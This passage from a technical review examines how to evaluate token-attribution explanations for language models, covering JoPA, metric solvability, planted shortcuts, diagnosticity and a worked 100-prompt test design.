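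LIME keeps the skip tokens fixed while it alters the rest of the prompt, so it never measures their effect. If the model's answer depended on a line break, as Gemma's did in Mohammadi's test, these explanations couldn't show it. Filtering also doesn't remove position bias, since a method that favours the end of the prompt will select the last word the filter allows.

Filtering also does not make attribution methods agree. Admoni and colleagues ranked five explanations per question by their consistency with the answer, once with LIME and once with a version of Integrated Gradients. The two methods ranked the same explanation first about 20 per cent of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60 per cent. Two random rankings of five items would give the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

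Removing tokens after attribution has a different drawback, because it can make a biased method look sensible. If punctuation ranked first in 40 per cent of prompts, the top word users see in those explanations actually ranked second or lower. The evaluator should therefore count the selected tokens before filtering and run the removal test on both the filtered and unfiltered lists.

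## One study that uses all three kinds of measure

Chang and colleagues applied probability, word overlap and semantic measures to the same explanations, so their results can be compared directly. They posted the work in 2024 as XPROMPT and published it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, as *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), short for joint prompt attribution. JoPA explains an output by searching for the prompt tokens whose removal makes that output least probable. The probability ratio measures that same probability, so a good score is harder to interpret.

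### Removing two words together

Suppose an evaluator removes four words from the doctor prompt, singly and in pairs, and rescores the original story each time. These invented figures are the drops in log-probability, in nats:

| Word removed | Alone | With "story" | With "doctor" | With "patient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "his" | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| "story" | 0.7 | – | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| "patient" | 0.4 | 1.1 | 5.0 | – |
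| "doctor" | 0.3 | 1.0 | – | 5.0 |

Either "doctor" or "patient" is enough to suggest a medical story, so removing only one causes a small drop. Removing both leaves nothing in the prompt that suggests medicine, and the drop is about seven times the sum of the two single drops. For every other pair, the drop from removing both words is just the sum of the single drops. A method that removes one token at a time would select "his" and "story", but removing both of those causes a drop of only 1.5.

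Chang and colleagues found a real case in a prompt that contained both "publishing" and "publish" and asked about getting a book into print. Masking either word alone left the model's response much the same in wording and meaning, but masking both changed it substantially.

### How the search works

An evaluator can try all 36 pairs in the doctor prompt, but a prompt of 100 tokens has 161,700 possible sets of three. JoPA therefore searches for a good set:

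1. Compute a gradient for each token, which measures how strongly the output's probability responds to a slight masking of that token in the full prompt.
2. Mask the *k* tokens with the largest gradients.
3. Pick one masked and one unmasked token at random, favouring larger gradients, and swap them.
4. Rescore the original output. Keep the swap if the probability has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
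5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.

In the invented example, a search that starts with "his" and "patient" (a drop of 1.2) can replace "his" with "doctor" and reach 5.0. A search that starts with "his" and "story" gets stuck, because replacing either word alone gives a drop below 1.5. It would have to replace both words at once to reach "doctor" and "patient". Using a gradient to choose the starting words doesn't rule this out, since a gradient also rates each token separately.

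Chang and colleagues ran the search three times with different random seeds, and the average probability ratios had standard deviations of at most 0.005. This small spread is weak evidence that the search is reliable, because every run uses the same gradient start. Their test with random starting sets is more informative. After one iteration, the average log-probability of the original output was −42.4 with the gradient start and −33.9 with a random start. After 50 iterations, the figures were −69.4 and −66.4. Random starts nearly caught up but didn't find better sets on average, so the gradient start probably doesn't often keep the search from finding better sets. The log-probability was still falling by about two between iterations 40 and 50, so 50 swaps don't exhaust the possible improvements.

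Using gradients to choose the swaps helped less. With uniform sampling, the search reached −67.5. Step 3 may be part of the reason, because it tends to release the masked token with the largest gradient, which is the most important one by this measure.

JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while Captum took between 1,170 and 1,807 seconds. Captum is the library from Miglani and colleagues, used here to remove one token at a time. Chang and colleagues attribute its long runtime to the way it extends the text token by token and reruns the model. Removing single tokens doesn't have to be slow, since a prompt of 50 tokens needs only about 50 rescorings, about as many as 50 swaps need.

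### The results

The main experiments used two chat models with seven billion parameters each, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. The prompts were 108 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, 120 technology news items for which the model wrote a headline (tldr_news), and 100 questions from mental health counselling (MHC). Every prompt had at least 15 words, and each method selected three tokens to mask. These are the results for LLaMA-2 on tldr_news. A higher KL divergence is better, and for the other measures lower is better.

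| Tokens masked | Probability ratio | KL divergence | BLEU | ROUGE-L F1 | Sentence-BERT cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.944 | 0.037 | 0.794 | 0.741 | 0.923 |
| Captum | 0.910 | 0.069 | 0.759 | 0.701 | 0.900 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.817 | 0.149 | 0.713 | 0.640 | 0.866 |
| JoPA | 0.604 | 0.394 | 0.692 | 0.612 | 0.841 |

The figures come from the paper's first version and are the same in the revised version, which has small corrections to a few others. For example, JoPA's ratio for LLaMA-2 on MHC was corrected from 0.710 to 0.701.

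The ratios are per token. The formula in the first version has no adjustment for length, but the revised one raises each probability to the power 1/*s*, where *s* is the length of the output. Random masking on MHC gave a ratio of 0.958, which would make a 100-token reply only about 1.4 per cent as likely as before. It is therefore unsurprising that the regenerated replies differed noticeably from the originals, although Chang and colleagues cite the ratio as a sign that small random changes don't significantly alter the output.

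All five measures rank the four methods in the same order, both in this table and across all six combinations of model and dataset. However, the five measures are not fully independent evidence. The KL divergence and the probability ratio come from the same rescoring, and their rank correlation is 0.98 across the 24 results for the two models (counting a low ratio and a high divergence as agreement). BLEU, ROUGE-L and the cosine all use the same regenerated texts. The agreement also depends on which methods are compared. When Chang and colleagues added two attention methods in the revised version, the measures no longer agreed on the middle of the ranking. On Vicuna with Alpaca, for example, they disagree about whether Captum or last-layer attention is better.

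The gaps between methods vary far more than the methods' ranking does. On LLaMA-2 with tldr_news, JoPA lowers the probability ratio by 0.340 more than random masking does, and Integrated Gradients lowers it by 0.127 more, so JoPA's effect is 2.68 times as large. For cosine similarity, the corresponding differences are 0.082 and 0.057, a ratio of 1.44. The next table gives this ratio for every combination, comparing JoPA with the next best method. The scales differ, so small differences between columns mean little.

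| Model and dataset | Next best method | Probability ratio | ROUGE-L F1 | Sentence-BERT cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, Alpaca | Captum | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.26 |
| LLaMA-2, tldr_news | Integrated Gradients | 2.68 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| LLaMA-2, MHC | Captum | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Vicuna, Alpaca | Captum | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.07 |
| Vicuna, tldr_news | Captum | 1.11 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Vicuna, MHC | Captum | 1.17 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

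On Vicuna with MHC, JoPA and Captum are practically tied on the text measures, with cosines of 0.620 and 0.627 and BLEU scores of 0.575 and 0.579. The cosine gap of 0.007 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.008 for JoPA's cosine over three runs on LLaMA-2 with the same dataset. That standard deviation understates the uncertainty because the runs used the same prompts, and another 100 prompts could shift the averages further.

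Chang and colleagues suggest that JoPA's lead is smaller on Vicuna because Vicuna is worse at inferring a masked word from the rest of the prompt. If a model can't infer the missing word, removing that word alone already changes the output a lot, so searching for combinations of words gains little. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how well either model infers missing words. JoPA also led on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, in a test of only 20 prompts.

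### Optimising an explanation for its own test

JoPA maximises *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x*′), the fall in the probability of the original output. Because *p*(*y* | *x*) is fixed for a given prompt and output, this is the same as minimising *p*(*y* | *x*′), which also minimises the probability ratio. An exhaustive search would therefore always get the best score on this ratio. JoPA's first place on the ratio is good evidence that its search works, but weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful than Captum's.

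Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, show that the problem is general. They say that an explanation solves a measure if no other explanation of the same input scores higher on it. For instance, scoring each word by the effect of removing it solves any test that correlates a method's scores with those effects, because the correlation is exactly 1. If the test really measures the quality of an explanation, there seems to be no reason to use any other method.

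A test that removes one word at a time may be too narrow. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", in which removing any single adjective may not change a classifier's decision. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do better because they remove or restore several words. Zhou and Shah average these scores over every stage from the full input to the empty one, so the scores depend only on the order in which words are removed or restored. A 19-word sentence has about 10^17 possible orders, too many to try, but each score is a sum over the stages, so a program can build a good order step by step. Their beam search tries each word in first place, keeps the best 100 partial orders, extends each with every remaining word, and continues until the orders are complete.

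They tested this on a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews. The sentences average 19 words. The search maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Sufficiency is a loss here, so lower is better.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
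| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The beam search wins, as it should. What is more useful is that its score gives an approximate ceiling.

LIME, which doesn't optimise for either measure, gets 90 per cent of the beam search's advantage over random scores, so a better method could gain little more on this test. JoPA's probability ratios allow the same kind of comparison. On tldr_news, Captum achieved 90 per cent of JoPA's effect beyond random masking with Vicuna, but only 10 per cent with LLaMA-2. On LLaMA-2, therefore, removing single tokens missed most of the effect that masking three tokens could have.

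Zhou and Shah's larger worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people optimise for it. A search could find explanations that do well on one test and badly on all others, or that exploit quirks of the model as an adversarial attack does. They report that the beam search explanations did well on average on other removal measures and were competitive in tests where the right answer was known. They found no strong evidence that the search exploited the model.

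Those results are for a classifier and short sentences, and Zhou and Shah accept that deleting words can produce inputs unlike the training data. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, the best explanations found by random search had much lower comprehensiveness when the classifiers had been trained on ablated text. Much of what a search finds may therefore depend on how the model reacts to unfamiliar input.

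Chang and colleagues can answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that JoPA gives a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation means only that the model would have been much less likely to produce this output if these tokens had been masked. A low probability ratio confirms this directly, so searching for the tokens is no more suspect than solving an equation and checking the answer by substitution.

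This works for the narrow claim, but Chang and colleagues also call the explanations faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its output. One of their examples shows how the two claims differ. They asked LLaMA-2 what happens to the price of a good when demand increases, and it began to explain supply and demand. When they masked "supply", "price" and "demand", the model replied that the question wasn't coherent and declined to answer. The counterfactual claim is true, but the original answer may have become improbable mainly because the prompt no longer made sense. Another example is better evidence that the masked words supplied content, because the model could still carry out the task. It had named the Golden State Warriors as the most successful team in the NBA. When they masked "most", "successful" and "NBA", it filled in the blank with a sentence about the best team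 in an office.

A search is more likely to produce broken prompts because it tries dozens of sets and keeps the most disruptive one, while the random baseline involves no such selection. A fairer comparison would allow the baseline the same number of rescorings and report the best of, say, 50 random sets for each prompt. If JoPA beat that baseline only narrowly, most of its lead over ordinary random masking would come from the number of attempts.

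### What the regenerated text adds

JoPA's search doesn't use the regenerated text, so BLEU, ROUGE-L and the cosine are a partly independent check. If the search had only found a way to lower one number, JoPA's lead should shrink on these measures. The best experiment for checking this is Chang and colleagues' larger one on LLaMA-2, which used 800 prompts each from Alpaca and tldr_news and all of MHC. Captum was too slow to include. Each figure below is again JoPA's effect beyond random masking divided by that of the next best method, which was Integrated Gradients on all three datasets.

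| Dataset | Probability ratio | BLEU | Sentence-BERT cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.83 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| tldr_news | 2.21 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| MHC | 1.80 | 1.32 | 1.34 |

JoPA stays ahead on every measure, but its lead is much smaller on those that compare the generated text. On tldr_news, the ROUGE-L F1 was 0.604 for JoPA and 0.607 for Integrated Gradients, while the probability ratios were 0.589 and 0.783. The headlines may have stayed similar because the most probable word at each step often remained the most probable, even as its probability fell. An evaluator who had only the probability ratio would greatly overestimate how differently the two explanations affect the text a user receives.

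JoPA's lead over Captum shows this pattern less clearly. On LLaMA-2 with Alpaca and MHC, the lead was at least as large on the text measures as on the ratio. That makes sense because Captum also chooses tokens by their effect on the output's probability, so the ratio favours both methods.

The text measures don't detect when masking has broken the prompt. When LLaMA-2 declined to answer the garbled question about supply and demand, all three kinds of measure would have given the masking a high score. The text measures also depend on the same masked prompt as the ratio. An evaluator could make the test more independent by removing the selected tokens differently than in the search, for example by replacing them with plausible alternatives instead of masking them. The evaluator could also select the tokens with one output and rescore a second output sampled from the same full prompt. Tokens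 that matter only to the exact wording of the first output would then no longer raise the score.

Zhou and Shah argue that researchers should also measure whether explanations are useful for some further task. Chang and colleagues tried this by using JoPA to detect jailbreaks, prompts that attackers have altered to get past a model's safety training. It detected all the prompts from one kind of attack and 91 per cent from another, but without a false alarm rate, these figures don't show how well it distinguishes jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

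## Checking the measures against known causes

If one attribution method gets a lower probability ratio than another, its explanations may be better, or the ratio may reward the wrong thing. The score alone doesn't show which, because nobody knows which words of the prompt produced the output. An evaluator can check the measure on outputs whose cause they fixed in advance. Kamp and colleagues did this with random labels, but there the right answer was that no token mattered. A fuller test needs a token known to affect the output. Such a test matters most for methods that search for explanations that score well on the measure.

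### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted known causes in the training data of text classifiers. They used film reviews from SST2 and IMDb, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent with copies of real texts, inserted special tokens found nowhere else into these copies, and labelled each copy by a rule. Under the simplest rule, one token determined the label. Under the second, that token counted only if another special token was also present. Under the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

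Two checks showed that the models used the shortcuts. BERT and an LSTM (an older kind of network that processes text word by word) got at least 99.7 per cent of the labels right on new texts with shortcuts. The same kinds of model trained on the original data got 50 per cent right on those texts, so nothing else in them helped to predict the label.

Bastings and colleagues then checked whether attribution methods ranked the planted tokens at the top. Precision is the share of the planted tokens among the top *k*, where *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut. If a method ranks the two tokens of a shortcut first and ninth, its precision is 0.5. They also report how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every planted token, which here is nine. These are the precisions on SST2:

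| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

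The best method for one model can be among the worst for the other, and a perfect score on one token doesn't carry over to two. Small settings also affect the scores. Each token's gradient is a vector, and averaging its components instead of taking its length lowered the precision for BERT on the one-token shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.4. The table's Integrated Gradients results for BERT use a blank input made of mask tokens. Using padding tokens instead lowered the precision on the ordered pair from 0.71 to 0.14.

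The gradient's success on BERT is surprising, since vanilla gradient came last among the real methods in Zhou and Shah's removal test. The classifiers differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. A planted shortcut also puts all the influence on one or two tokens, while the evidence in an ordinary review is spread over many words, so a method could be good at finding a decisive token and poor at ordering weaker ones. Each result also comes from a single training run.

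This experiment tests attribution methods. To test a *measure*, an evaluator can use it to score two explanations, one consisting of the planted tokens and the other of different tokens, and see which scores higher.

### One decisive fact in the prompt

Anyone can plant a known cause in a prompt, whereas few evaluators can retrain a large generative model. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) introduces an attribution method for generative models and tests it on prompts with two segments, only the second of which contains the answer to a question. It computes attributions for the first token of the model's answer and compares the weight on the two segments. GPT-4o and GPT-5 mark the tokens in the second segment that are needed for a correct answer.

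These marks show where the answer is, not necessarily what the model used. If the tested model had already learned the answer in training, a faithful explanation might give the second segment little weight and lose points for it. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human answer keys also applies to machine-made ones.

Invented facts avoid most of this problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes language models on synthetic facts absent from their earlier training, so the documents that define a fact are its only possible source. The paper then varies one property at a time, for instance by repeating each fact in more documents or adding distractors that resemble the query. The paper covers reliance on training documents rather than prompt words, but invented facts also work in a prompt, because a model can't remember a detail such as the colour of a filing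 cabinet in a fictional clinic.

The evaluator also has to score the right part of the output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a test must alter the features an explanation is allowed to name and then rescore the quantity it is meant to explain. If a planted word determines which colour the model names, a score for the whole page of output could miss that word's effect.

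Checking whether the scores add up correctly can't replace such tests, because it gives little information about whether the ranking is useful. Some methods, including Integrated Gradients, are designed so that their scores add up to the total change in the output. In the paper's experiments on generative models, the error in this sum had a rank correlation of only −0.26 with the faithfulness gap in a deletion test and −0.22 in an insertion test.

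### Measures that disagree

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, show that two measures can conflict badly. They used four methods to explain why a classifier labelled the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" positive. On sufficiency, the method that removes one word at a time ranked first and LIME ranked last. On a measure that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the label changes, LIME ranked first and the word-removal method ranked last. Both measures put the same methods second and third, but the rank correlation over all four was −0.8.

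To decide which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a measure *F* prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here *u* ≻ *v* means *u* is truly more faithful than *v*, and *u* ≻_F *v* means *u* is more faithful according to *F*. Since nobody knows the true order, they paired the output of a real attribution method with random scores and assumed the real output was more faithful. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a CNN (a network that looks at short runs of words). The table gives the average percentage of pairs in which each measure rated the real output as more faithful.

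| Measure | BERT | CNN | Average model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Correlation as tokens return in order | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation with removing each token | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Label change after removing the top token | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are accurate and require little computation. The poor result in the last row is partly due to counting ties as failures. Removing one word rarely changes a label, so most pairs tie at zero. If each tie earned half a point, BERT's score could be as high as 54 per cent, which is still close to guessing.

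The assumption about the pairs also limits how finely diagnosticity can rank the measures. Chan and colleagues prove that if a fraction ε of the pairs might be in the wrong order, the estimate can be off by up to ε. An ε of 5 per cent would hide the differences between the top three measures on BERT. Some of the real explanations came from removing words, which favours measures that do the same. Telling real explanations from random scores is also easier than choosing between two methods that both look reasonable, which is what an evaluator has to do in practice.

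The percentages that Zhao and Aletras report for their soft and hard tests are also diagnosticities. Their 39.4 per cent for a normalised version of hard comprehensiveness is about half of what Chan and colleagues found for the ordinary version, so a measure's diagnosticity can't be carried over to other models, datasets or versions of the formula.

Newer work finds similar disagreements on generative models. In Huang and Chan's tests, their own method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first on π-Soft-NC. When they removed whole words in order of importance, it came second on Llama and third on Mistral, and it did slightly worse than that when they restored the words. They think this is because Grad-ELLM spreads its scores over many words, so a little noise changes the order. Soft tests are less sensitive to these changes. In the experiments by Rezaee and colleagues, string matching ranked first or sixth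 depending on the measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, cites a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that the highest-ranked method on one measure often ranks lowest on another. It recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

### Written explanations with a known cause

A stronger test needs pairs of explanations whose faithfulness ranking doesn't depend on an assumption about attribution methods. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such pairs by changing what a model treats as fact. They edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another copy to treat her as a lawyer. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is then faithful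 to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. For the first copy, a good measure should score the researcher explanation higher than the lawyer explanation.

The tested measures are for explanations and reasoning that a model writes in words, so the results apply to token attributions only by analogy. Four of the measures alter the written reasoning and record how far the model's support for its answer falls. Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with dots, Early Answering cuts it short, Adding Mistakes inserts errors, and Paraphrasing rewords it. For Paraphrasing, unlike the other three, a small change counts as faithful. CC-SHAP compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. Simulatability checks whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer.

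The table shows the share of pairs that each measure ordered correctly, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The models are Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and the CC-SHAP figures are for reasoning written before the answer.

| Measure | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Multi-step, Qwen | Multi-step, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
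| Filler Tokens | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.630 | 0.843 | 0.682 | 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.566 | 0.724 | 0.468 | 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 | 0.427 | 0.614 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.385 | 0.448 | 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.488 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.512 |

Only Filler Tokens was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. A fourth task, on analogies between capital cities, is missing from the table because the edits often failed. A faithful explanation should be more probable under the edited model than an unfaithful one, but this held for fewer than half the pairs on that task. Zaman and Srivastava therefore call those results unreliable, which shows that evaluators need to check even the causes they plant.

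The conclusion depended on how the measures were scored. In the first version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the measures often failed to beat random guessing. Filler Tokens scored 0.280 on facts with Gemma in that version and 0.893 in the published one. The first version counted ties as failures and used the absolute size of the change in the model's support for its answer. The published version gives half a point for ties and counts only a fall in support as evidence of faithfulness. The sign matters because replacing a misleading explanation with dots can make the model more confident, and taking the absolute value counts that increase as evidence of faithfulness. An evaluator who takes absolute values in a removal test makes the same mistake, by rewarding an explanation for naming words that made the output less likely.

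The form of the replacement also mattered. The original Filler Tokens test replaces each character with three dots, which produces very long strings of dots. Replacing the whole explanation with just three dots raised diagnosticity on every task except counting. This fits the evidence from prompt ablation that unnatural inputs interfere with the scores.

### What agreement proves

Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose that three measures each identify the better of two explanations 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2 per cent of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8 per cent, so a unanimous result is right about 98 per cent of the time. If their errors always occur on the same prompts, the three measures always agree and are right 80 per cent of the time, so using all three is no better than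 using one.

Measures that share an ablation can all be wrong for the same reason. For instance, when masking garbled a question about supply and demand and LLaMA-2 rejected it, all three kinds of measure would have given the masking a high score for the same bad reason.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of written reasoning in many languages, compares three measures under the same interventions. The correlation between any two was at least 0.67, and the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in log-probability was 0.92 to 1.00. The paper reasonably cites this as evidence that its conclusions don't depend on the choice of measure. But those last two measures are calculated from the same two probabilities, so their agreement can't show whether the intervention was sound.

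*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two separate requirements for faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a chosen set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have trained on inputs altered in the same way. Masking words is therefore valid only for a model that saw masked text in training, a strict condition that most chat models fail. Agreement among the three measures isn't enough to show faithfulness, because they can agree perfectly about the effects of an invalid intervention.

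Agreement between ablations is stronger evidence when the ablations work in different ways. If deleting a word, replacing it with a plausible alternative and blocking attention to it all favour the same explanation, the result is much less likely to be due to broken grammar.

### A test with 100 prompts

An evaluator can check all three kinds of measure with 100 short prompts like this one:

"The waiting room of the Velmora clinic opens at nine. Its records are in a green cabinet. What colour is the cabinet?"

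The clinic is invented, and the colour is a random choice for each prompt. "Green" is therefore the decisive word, and deleting it leaves a grammatical sentence. The procedure is as follows:

1. Check the cause. Replace "green" with other colours and confirm that the answer changes to match. Then delete it and confirm that the model rarely names the right colour. Discard prompts that fail, before computing any scores.
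2. Write three one-word explanations. The correct one is "green". The random one is a word drawn from the first sentence, which has nothing to do with the question. The third is the most common English word in that sentence, usually "the".
3. Delete one occurrence of each word in turn, rescore the original answer and generate a new one.
4. For each measure, record whether "green" gets the highest score. If two explanations tie for first place, give each half a point, and if all three tie, a third.

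The random word must not come from the question, because deleting "colour" could change the answer as much as deleting "green" does, and a measure that ranked "colour" first might be right.

All the figures in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose the original answer is "The cabinet is green":

| Word deleted | New answer | Drop in log-probability | 1 − ROUGE-L F1 | 1 − cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
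| "green" (correct) | "The colour is not given" | 5.2 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| "opens" (random) | "Green" | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "the" (most common) | "The cabinet is green" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The probability and the cosine rank the correct explanation first. Word overlap ranks "opens" first, because the answer "Green" shares only one word with the original, while "The colour is not given" shares two. This error comes only from how briefly the model answered and is unrelated to the planted cause.

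With *n* prompts, let *p̂* be the share on which a measure ranks the correct explanation first. The Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, with *z* = 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Measure | Correct explanation first | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in log-probability | 94 of 100 | 87.5 to 97.2 per cent |
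| Embedding cosine | 86 of 100 | 77.9 to 91.5 per cent |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 78 of 100 | 68.9 to 85.0 per cent |

Guessing would give 33 per cent, so all three measures pass easily. The formula assumes that each prompt either succeeds or fails. If there are many ties, the evaluator can instead draw 100 prompts from the set with replacement, recompute the share, repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results.

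The probability and the cosine have overlapping intervals, but both measures scored the same prompts, so it is better to compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose that both are right on 85 prompts, only the probability is right on 9, only the cosine is right on 1, and both are wrong on 5. If the measures were equally good, the ten prompts on which they differ would be like ten coin tosses. A split of at least 9 to 1 in either direction would then have about a 2 per cent chance of occurring, so this result is fairly good evidence that the probability is the better measure here.

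Both measures fail on five prompts, but if their errors were independent, they would both fail on fewer than one (6 per cent of 14 per cent of the prompts). The evaluator should rerun these five with a different ablation, such as changing "opens" to "closes" instead of deleting it. If both measures then rank "green" first, the deletion caused both measures' errors.

A measure that does well here has passed an easy test. A harder test would set the correct word against a plausible wrong one, such as "blue" in a sentence about the clinic's door. Repeating the decisive fact would make the test harder still, because the correct explanation must then name both mentions of "green". Bastings and colleagues' results for two-token shortcuts support including such prompts. Dozens of words each have a small influence on a long story, so there is no single decisive word to plant, and the error rates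 from short answers may not apply.
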